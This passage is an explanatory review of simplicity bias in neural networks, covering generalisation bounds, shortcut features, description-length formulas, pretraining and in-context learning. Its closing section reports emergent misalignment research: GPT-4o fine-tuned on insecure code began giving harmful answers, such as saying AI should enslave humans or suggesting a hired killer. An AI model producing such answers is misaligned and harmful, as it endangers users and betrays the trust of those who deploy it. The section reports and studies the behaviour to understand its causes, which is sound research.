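How networks come to favour simple functions is a separate question from why that preference leads to accurate predictions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the accounts above leave the second question unanswered. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, and a neural network's class is far too large for them. The newer accounts appeal to a property of the single function the network settles on, such as small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to good generalisation as the classical theorems do for capacity.

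They think the word "simplicity" obscures the gap. In the classical case, researchers first proved a theorem about low capacity, then called it simplicity because it resembles what people mean by the word. In the newer accounts, researchers find that a network favours functions with small weights and call this a form of Occam's razor, relying on the authority of a principle that was proved for something else. These properties also depend on how one writes the function down, so the choice of description is part of the assumption.

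Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the related claim that the world is simple implausible in general, and of little use for explaining why networks succeed. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued more narrowly in 2025 that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding. This could explain why networks succeed with images, but it is not a general principle, and it is not clear that the regularities amount to simplicity.

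### Bounds that use prior mass

The best reply is that theorems of roughly the right kind already exist. They measure a function by its prior mass, the probability that random weights produce it. As Pakman and colleagues explain, Yakir Berchenko and Gon Buzaglo's group each developed such an argument in 2024, using guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. If a draw produces the target function with probability p, the method tries at most about 1/p functions on average before it finds one that fits. The reasoning behind the Occam bound then applies to that number, which is smaller than the number of functions the network could express.

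If p is one in a million, for example, 1,000 training examples limit the error to about 1.7 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails. Counting the weights instead would give a useless result, because writing out 76,000 two-valued weights takes 76,000 bits, which puts the Occam bound far above 100 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues use a related bound that doesn't require knowing the target. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m examples in the training set S. The expected error of a randomly sampled network that fits S is at most about ln(1/P(S))/m, leaving out some smaller terms. If random weights fit 1,000 yes-or-no labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 7 per cent.

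This bound resolves the random-label puzzle because it can give the same network a strong guarantee on real labels and none on random ones. A bound based on the capacity of the class would have to be the same for both. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 examples, and their probabilities add up to one, so the average labelling has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For typical random labels, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

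Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to compression bounds applies here too, since the limit is low only if the functions that fit the data have a high prior weight. But one can again check this assumption, at least in principle, because that weight, P(S), depends only on the network and the training data.

This theorem does not yet explain why trained networks generalise, for two reasons. First, the bound covers networks sampled at random, and gradient descent does not sample at random. Gradient descent did better than random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments and in Pakman's, but the grokking results show that it can also do worse, so the guarantee doesn't carry over automatically. Second, like the Occam bound, this one holds whatever kind of function the prior favours. The link to simplicity comes from experiments showing that ordinary networks give simple functions most weight,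 and the most detailed of those experiments concern functions of seven inputs.

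## When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A network's preference for simple functions can lead it to learn a rule its designers did not want. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not after a distribution shift.

### Birds and backgrounds

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2020. The task is to classify the bird in each image as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how Sagawa's group cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. In the test images, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

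*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists a training set of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would classify 95 per cent of these images correctly. It would classify only half the test images correctly, and would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong.

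A standard image network got 93.6 per cent of the test images right overall, and 74.9 per cent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, so that the background predicted every label, accuracy fell to 68.4 per cent overall and 33.4 per cent in the worst combination. The network had still learned something about birds, since using only the background would have given 50 per cent overall and 0 per cent in the worst combination.

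Networks rely on water or forest backgrounds, presumably because these fill most of an image and can be recognised from little detail. But there is no exact way to compare how simple a background and a bird are in a photograph.

### Features of graded simplicity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to make this comparison. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In their simplest feature, "no" examples have values between −1 and −0.1 and "yes" examples between 0.1 and 1, so one straight piece separates them. In a more complex feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

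One dataset had a single one-cut feature and 49 five-band features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the one-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others left their predictions unchanged. Networks still relied on the one-cut feature when there were 249 banded ones. They could learn the banded features, and reached 100 per cent accuracy with them once the one-cut feature was removed.

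The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without distribution shift, because networks can rely on the simplest feature when others predict better. In another dataset, noise limited the one-cut feature to 95 per cent accuracy, while every seven-band feature was still 100 per cent accurate. The networks used only the noisy feature and scored between 94 and 95 per cent on new cases. They got more than 98 per cent of the training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

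Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, but most of their evidence comes from datasets designed to have one very simple feature. They hypothesise that real shortcuts are also simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that such experiments lacked a general definition of a feature, and gave a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer.

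### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this behaviour is that learning an easy feature removes the pressure to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation".

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is the logistic loss described earlier. An example's influence on the next correction is one minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label. At the start this probability is about 0.5, so the influence is also about 0.5. If an easy feature soon raises the probability to 0.99, the influence drops to 0.01, and a harder feature that has to be learned from the same examples receives about a fiftieth of its initial signal.

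*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) showed the effect with two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now learned a boundary that used only one coordinate and passed very close to the data. Longer training, smaller weights and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

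In very wide networks with two classes and two features of different strengths, learning one feature affects learning the other. Making the stronger feature stronger provably reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from one feature, so other features keep receiving some training signal. They tested it on coloured digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network relying on shape could reach only 75 per cent accuracy. On the test images, a network with standard training scored 23.7 per cent, and one with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey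 digits scored 73 per cent.

The improved network had still learned the colour but was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare learning the colour to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm by itself, but it leaves the learner with no reason to learn chess.

They chose the settings for this experiment using the test data, which designers would not normally have. They also point out that starvation can be useful when new cases come from the same source as the training data, because ignoring weaker features then helps prevent overfitting.

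### The sample size at which the preferred rule changes

Gradient starvation explains why a network may stop at the first useful feature, but it does not say how much data would make the network give that feature up. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this using two-part minimum description length. They treat a trained network as if it had picked the model that gives the shortest description of the training labels. The expected cost of describing N labels with a model p, leaving out a part that is the same for every model, is

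cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label from predicting with p instead of the true probabilities. D(p) excludes the labels' own randomness, which no model can remove.

Suppose model A is simpler and model B predicts better. Their costs are equal when L(A) + N × D(A) = L(B) + N × D(B), so the preferred model changes at

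N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (D(A) − D(B)).

A learner with a simplicity bias favours the simpler rule, A, until it has seen enough examples for B's better predictions to outweigh its extra complexity. This takes more examples if B is much more complex, and fewer if B predicts much better.

The table applies the formula to three rules for the bird task, using made-up numbers. The robust rule uses the bird. The environment-specific rule identifies where a photograph was taken and adds memorised information about that place.

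| Rule | L | D | Cost for 1,000 images | Cost for 20,000 images | Cost for 200,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | 100 bits | 0.30 | **400** | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Robust | 1,100 bits | 0.05 | 1,150 | **2,100** | 11,100 |
| Environment-specific | 5,100 bits | 0 | 5,100 | 5,100 | **5,100** |

More data helps because the shortcut is simpler than the robust rule but fits the training labels less well. The learner switches to the robust rule at (1,100 − 100)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4,000 images. More varied data also helps, because it makes the shortcut less accurate. If the shortcut's D rose from 0.30 to 0.55, the learner would switch at 2,000 images. But if the shortcut predicted the training labels as well as the robust rule did, the denominator would be zero and no amount of data would cause a switch. Removing the 240 exceptions from Waterbirds would make the background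 such a shortcut.

The environment-specific rule is more complex than the robust one, so the learner settles on it only with more data, at (5,100 − 1,100)/0.05, or 80,000 images. More data hurts here because the environment-specific rule may fail in places the learner has never seen. The learner therefore settles on the robust rule only between 4,000 and 80,000 images. Designers could not tell that they had passed the upper limit by checking accuracy on held-out images from the same source, because the environment-specific rule does predict those images better.

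Such a range does not always exist. If the environment-specific rule took only 1,200 bits, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to that rule at about 3,670 images, and the robust rule would never take the fewest bits in total.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on another set of coloured digits. The task was again to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red. In the other, the colours were reversed, so colour and environment together determined the label.

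In the test of the simple shortcut, three-quarters of the images were in one environment. Colour alone predicted the label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. Encoding the labels using colour takes about 0.81 more bits per label than using shape, so by the formula, the learner switches to shape about 1,230 images later for each extra 1,000 bits needed to describe the shapes.

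To test a substitute rule more complex than the robust one, the researchers split the images equally between the environments, so colour alone was useless. They also changed 15 per cent of the labels, which limited shape to 85 per cent accuracy. They gave each image a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, combine it with the colour and get every label right. Encoding each label takes about 0.61 more bits with the shape rule than with the watermark rule, so each 1,000 bits of extra description the watermark rule needs delays the learner's switch to it by about 1,640 images.

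The formula includes L, the description length of a rule, which nobody can read directly from a network's weights. Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learns the rule, so a rule counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on growing amounts of this data, and measured how well each network predicted the next batch of labels. L is the total number of bits lost before reaching the final level of accuracy. For example, if a network loses 1 bit per label on the first 100 labels, 0.5 on the next 200, 0.1 on the next 1,000, and nothing after that, L is 300 bits.

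They then trained networks on the unshuffled images, with training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. With the simple shortcut, networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. With watermarks, networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes and on the watermark rule at larger ones.

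Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because it would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when the colours were noisier, and they kept using the robust rule for longer when there were more watermark patterns.

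This is good evidence that the formula describes how these features compete, but weaker evidence that networks minimise description length in general, because the estimate of L already reflects how fast the same kind of network learns each feature. Marty and colleagues also used only small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and simple images, because estimating L requires training many networks from scratch.

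The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate features. Real networks mix features, and even in this experiment they shifted gradually from using one feature to using another, although the formula predicts a sudden change. In ordinary photographs, where many features each partly predict the label, there may be no clear switch.

### A complexity cost that grows with the data

The compression formula treats the cost of describing a model as fixed. In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, the cost grows with the amount of data. The theory describes a Bayesian learner that gives a prior weight to every setting of a network's parameters. It compares regions of settings by their free energy, which is lower when a region has more weight after the learner has seen the data. For N examples, the free energy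 is roughly

F = N × E + λ ln N,

where E is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the region's complexity.

The logarithm appears because more data rules out more settings. After N examples, only settings whose average loss is within about 1/N of the lowest possible remain plausible. Their share of the region shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln N.

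Suppose a shortcut has a λ of 10, and the robust rule has a λ of 60 and a loss that is lower by 0.05 per example. The learner switches when 0.05 × N equals 50 × ln N, at about 9,100 examples. Someone who measured the difference in complexity penalty at 1,000 examples and treated it as fixed would predict a switch at about 6,900.

The two formulas differ more when the rules fit equally well. The simpler rule's advantage then stays the same under a fixed penalty, however much data arrives, but grows with the data under a logarithmic one. If the two values of λ differ by 2, going from 1,000 examples to a million multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler rule by a million. Under the logarithmic penalty, more data of the same kind would therefore make a perfectly predictive shortcut harder to replace.

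The two formulas are more similar than they look. Watanabe's theory also implies that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss after n examples is about λ/n, which adds up to a total that grows like λ ln N over N examples. For such a learner, the estimate of L from learning speed would therefore also keep rising slowly. But the free-energy formula is an approximation for large N, and gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so neither formula is guaranteed to predict what a trained network does.

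### Tasks that suit a weaker bias

If a strong simplicity bias can be harmful, weakening it might help on some tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by having a program design a network's activation function for each dataset. The program repeatedly trained a network from new random weights, checked it on held-out data and adjusted the function to improve the result. The researchers measured complexity by adding up how much a network's output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

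The designed activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, the standard one, at classifying small images. Some closely resembled a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used. But the designed functions did clearly better on the same images when the networks had to predict a class number as a quantity instead of choosing a category. Networks that computed more complex functions were also more accurate at this task.

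Results were similar on sixteen tabular datasets. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide data with sharp cuts, and networks with designed functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low. On modular addition, an arithmetic task known for grokking, the designed functions let networks learn the general rule about ten times as fast.

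Teney and colleagues also used images that combined a digit with a photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance. An activation function designed for the photographs shifted the network towards them, but with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. To design that function, the program needed information that the training data did not contain, namely validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label.

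A weaker bias does not always help after a distribution shift. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of larger networks trained to match images with text. They measured simplicity by how much more a network responds to broad patterns in an image than to fine detail. Strengthening the bias raised one network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent, but cut its accuracy on one type of deliberately altered image from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent. The best strength also depended on the network and the dataset, so neither weakening nor strengthening the bias is right in general.

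Simplicity bias can also cause harm where there is no obvious shortcut. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) argue that even with balanced data, a network may perform worse on one group than another just because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

### Training varied models

Designers can train many networks to solve the same task in different ways, instead of choosing one strength of bias. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did this by adding a penalty that is high when two networks' outputs would respond in the same way to small changes in the input. If ordinary training always finds the simplest solution, forcing the networks to differ must lead some of them to more complex ones.

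They tested this on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Every block predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test. The table shows the best network's accuracy on each test, where chance is 50 per cent.

| Block that still predicts the label | Ordinary training, 32 networks | Varied training, 96 networks | Training with only that block predictive |
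|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Starting from different random weights did not help, because all 32 ordinary networks used the digit. Spectral decoupling also failed, with accuracy close to 50 per cent on the other three blocks, so although it worked with coloured digits, it does not work for every shortcut.

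Gains on more realistic images were small. On a dataset of people doing six activities, with different surroundings in training and testing (such as climbing on rock and on ice), the best network's accuracy rose from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 82.9 to 84.2 per cent. Teney and colleagues picked the best network by its test results, so these figures show what is possible with perfect selection.

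Somebody still has to make that selection, and they cannot make it from the training data alone. Teney and colleagues point out that the photographs of activities would work equally well for training a model to recognise places. Designers need a few examples from changed conditions, or some other knowledge of which feature matters.

### Adding data that break the link

Designers can also supply that knowledge before training, by adding examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. Roder and Schweighofer automate this by marking the bird in 287 Waterbirds images and training a network to find the birds in the rest. Another network fills in the background where each bird was cut out, and the program then pastes birds onto backgrounds at random. The table compares this method with others by their accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each gets wrong most often.

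| Method | Trained with the 240 exceptions | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier method that uses exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

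Group DRO and DFR make better use of the exceptions but cannot help when there are none. The compression formula leads to the same expectation, because giving the exceptions more weight makes the background a worse predictor, and that cannot happen if the background predicts every label. Background swapping creates new exceptions, but only because someone has specified that the background should not matter. It would not help with a shortcut on the bird itself.

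High scores on Waterbirds may also overstate how robust a method is. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species among the birds on unusual backgrounds, most existing methods tested became notably less accurate on their worst group. The dataset also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds.

These remedies mostly target shortcuts that are simpler than the intended rule. Some of them could make things worse when the substitute is more complex. With watermarked digits, for example, weakening the simplicity bias would make the patterns easier to memorise, and a network would probably stop relying on the digit's shape sooner. Removing the watermarks would work, and so would giving each image a new random pattern, because the network could not then use the watermarks to identify the environment.

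## How pretraining changes what is simple for a model

The networks that learned coloured digits started from random weights, so they had to learn every feature from the training images. By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict words in a huge body of general text, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. By the time fine-tuning starts, the model already represents many features of language and of the world. A rule that uses one of these features therefore takes few further bits to describe, even if its description would be long for a learner starting from random weights.

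### The cost of a rule before and after pretraining

Suppose a model has to learn whether the main verb of a sentence ends in "-ing". The answer is yes for "The dog that barked is sleeping" and no for "The dog that is barking sleeps". The table uses made-up figures to compare how complex this rule is for two learners.

| Part of the description | Learner with no knowledge of language | Pretrained model |
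|---|---|---|
| Which of 3,000 words are verbs, and in what form | 9,000 bits | 0 |
| How to find the main verb | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Which existing concept to use, out of about a million | 0 | 20 bits |
| Which answer means "yes" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total | 10,001 bits | 21 bits |

To guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of failure, the Occam bound needs about 139,000 examples for the 10,001-bit description and about 350 for the 21-bit one. The 21 bits don't include the pretrained model, which would take billions of bits to write down. The bound allows this because developers finished the model before anyone drew the fine-tuning examples, so the description language doesn't depend on them. Pretraining in effect changes that language, which here shortens one rule by 9,980 bits. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is why pretraining lets models learn complex rules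 from less data, but they did not test it. It also remains open whether the same saving applies to the goals designers intend.

A short rule may still not be the shortest one that fits the training data. Suppose every "yes" sentence in training also contains the word "the". Picking one word out of 3,000 takes about 12 bits, so the rule "yes if the sentence contains 'the'" takes 13 bits, with or without pretraining. That is 8 bits shorter than the verb rule, so the prior favours it by 256 to 1. But an efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that are used more often. If the form of the main verb were among the model's thousand most-used concepts, naming it would take about 10 bits, and the verb rule would become the shorter one. For the verb rule to be the simpler one, pretraining therefore has to make the model use the concept often as well as create it.

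### Measuring the cost

A pretrained model can need very little additional information to learn a new task. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) restricted fine-tuning to a small number of random directions in the space of a model's weights, so anyone with the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from a random seed and one number per direction. About 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte, were enough for a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

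Another method trains a small classifier on a model's internal representation of each sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, pointed out that the classifier is often not much more accurate with a pretrained model than with a random one. They proposed measuring description length instead, because it also reflects how large a classifier, or how much data, is needed to reach that accuracy.

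*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied this measure to models with different amounts of pretraining. On many tasks, the classifier's description began to shrink once the model had seen enough text. However, the description was generally shortest for models with random weights, perhaps because a classifier that learns little takes few bits to describe. A short description is evidence that a rule is simple for the model only if the classifier has learned that rule.

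Marty's group estimated description length from the bits a network loses while it is still learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this method firmer support by proving that the loss is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that such measures suit fine-tuning, where the number of weights is a poor guide to how complex the learned change is.

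### Grammar against surface cues

Models can represent a concept long before they prefer to use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a language model Facebook released in 2019. They pretrained three versions on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and compared them with the released model, which was trained on about 30 billion.

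They paired four grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb, with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In each of the 20 resulting tasks, both features predicted every training label, but they predicted opposite labels for the test sentences. The test sentences also had different structures from the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

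In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most models learned most features. The exceptions were two grammatical features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. When a surface feature and a grammatical feature both fitted the data, every model except the released RoBERTa mostly used the surface feature, and the released RoBERTa still used it much of the time.

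Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with ones in which the surface feature gave the wrong label. The table shows roughly what share had to be replaced before models began to generalise by the grammatical rule rather than the surface rule. The last column gives the number of bits needed to list that many exceptions to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions needed | Bits to list the exceptions |
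|---|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% | More than 803 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 291 to 803 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 111 to 291 |
| About 30 billion | Close to none | Close to 0 |

If these models minimised total description length, the grammatical rule would be 111 to 291 bits longer than the surface rule for the model pretrained on a billion words, and about the same length for the released model. Networks don't follow that principle exactly, so these figures only roughly express the trend.

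Results also varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Most models ignored sentence length even when the training data contained no exceptions to it, but strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters. More pretraining may not be the only cause of the trend. Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for smaller amounts of text, and the released model had also trained on news and other web pages that their own models had not.

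### When the grammatical rule is simpler

A rule that looks complex for one task may be the simplest way to predict all of the pretraining text. To turn "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary verb gives this result, and so does a hierarchical rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim will bark", which the linear rule turns into the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

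In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on five tasks with this ambiguity. The networks started from random weights, with no prior knowledge of language. The researchers compared several training objectives, including predicting every word from the words before it, the usual way to pretrain language models.

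Only that objective consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, networks trained with it produced the right first word in about 75 per cent of the test sentences that separated the rules, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100 per cent. No other objective averaged more than 60 per cent, even with different network sizes. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had found a strong preference for the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier networks being trained only to produce the output sentence, and not also to predict the input.

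To explain the preference, they compared grammars on a simpler task, choosing the verb form in sentences like "the dog near the cats barks". The hierarchical grammar matches the verb to its subject, and the linear grammar matches it to the nearest noun. They also included two extremes, a grammar that lists every sentence pattern separately and one that lets any type of word follow any other. They gave each grammar a prior, which was lower the more symbols and rules the grammar needed, and a score for how probable it made the training patterns.

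The table gives the logarithms of the prior, the fit and their product. Values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | 120 sentence patterns: prior / fit / total | 12 sentence patterns: prior / fit / total |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 / −639 / **−1,006** | −169 / −34 / −203 |
| Linear | −619 / −616 / −1,235 | −190 / −30 / −220 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 / −574 / −5,141 | −281 / −30 / −311 |
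| Any order | −58 / −2,297 / −2,355 | −51 / −121 / **−172** |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical one. The hierarchical grammar therefore scores best overall, and transformers trained on these patterns produced the hierarchical verb almost every time. With 12 patterns, the any-order grammar scores best, and transformers produced the hierarchical verb only about half the time. Both training sets had 50,000 sentences, so the variety of patterns made the difference.

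The explanation is plausible but rests on two cases. With 12 patterns, the hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one, so comparing only those two grammars would have wrongly predicted a hierarchical preference. The explanation works only if the any-order grammar is also a candidate. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they did not show that the transformers contain these grammars.

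The researchers also found that a network may not settle on a single rule. After 15,000 steps of training on English questions, one network followed the hierarchical rule in 30 per cent of the cases where the two rules give different answers. By switching off different sets of its components, they obtained one smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule in these cases and another that never did. Both smaller networks remained present for most of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fitted, they could no longer find a smaller network that followed the linear rule.

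Pretraining can give a model a preference for hierarchical generalisations that carries into a later task. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen in which models acquired this preference from pretraining on either Wikipedia or speech to young children. It took orders of magnitude less text with the speech to children.

### Memorising tasks or learning the method

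A pretrained model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It might recognise a task from its training or work out a new one from the examples.

Suppose a model sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next colour. In training it saw only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent. A memorising strategy works out which of the two urns it is probably looking at. A general strategy counts the colours drawn so far. If a new urn is half red, the general strategy's prediction approaches 50 per cent as it sees more balls. The memorising strategy settles on the 20 per cent urn, which is the closer match, and predicts 20 per cent.

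Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on tasks of this kind and on regression and classification problems. The networks memorised the tasks when there were few of them and used the general strategy when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they often learned the general strategy first, then switched to memorising as training continued.

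Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training data better, but it takes more bits because the network has to store every task. In their model, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing code and data for each strategy. The constants γ and α, and a third one inside C, came from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. The odds are even when

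N = (C / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

This resembles the crossover formula for shortcuts, except that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed before the model switches to memorising. More tasks also make ΔL smaller, because a long enough list of urns gives nearly the same predictions as the general strategy. With enough tasks, the model might never switch to memorising.

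The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely with only three fitted constants for each type of problem. On regression problems, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented as a lower penalty for complexity. The intended strategy is the simpler one here, so a weaker simplicity bias makes the failure more likely, as with the watermarked digits.

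These problems have only two serious candidate strategies, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on the kinds of sequence used in training. Pretraining on ordinary text involves far more strategies, most of which nobody can write as code to compress.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour far outside the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests.

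They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and coherence. About 20 per cent were misaligned, which in this test included praising Nazi ideology, suggesting a hired killer and saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

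A narrow rule, writing insecure code when asked for code, was enough to fit the training examples. Behaving harmfully on every subject would have fit them equally well. The model learned something in between, since it gave misaligned answers more often when the questions asked for a format closer to the training data, such as a Python string.

Several control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce similar behaviour either. The effect did appear in a pretrained model that had not had the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant, so the later training is not necessary. However, that test had to put the questions inside a web program, where insecure code and misaligned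 answers are hard to tell apart.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how common it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on medical, financial or sports material and found that 27 to 35 per cent of their answers to 168 questions were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. But Betley and colleagues cite reports of it in models with as few as half a billion weights.

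A single misalignment rate may not describe the change well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the same rate on the original eight questions and found that they misbehaved in different ways. It also warns against counting a loss of ability as misalignment.

### Possible explanations

Betley and colleagues do not identify a definite cause, but they suggest that the intent a model infers from the examples matters. This would explain why training on insecure code has little effect when the user in the examples asks for it. They also discuss evidence that many harmful behaviours share internal features. Other groups have found patterns of activity that correspond to a harmful character, and adding or removing these patterns changes the rate of misaligned answers. This is good evidence about how the behaviour works inside a trained model, but it does not fully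 explain why training strengthens a general feature instead of a narrow one.

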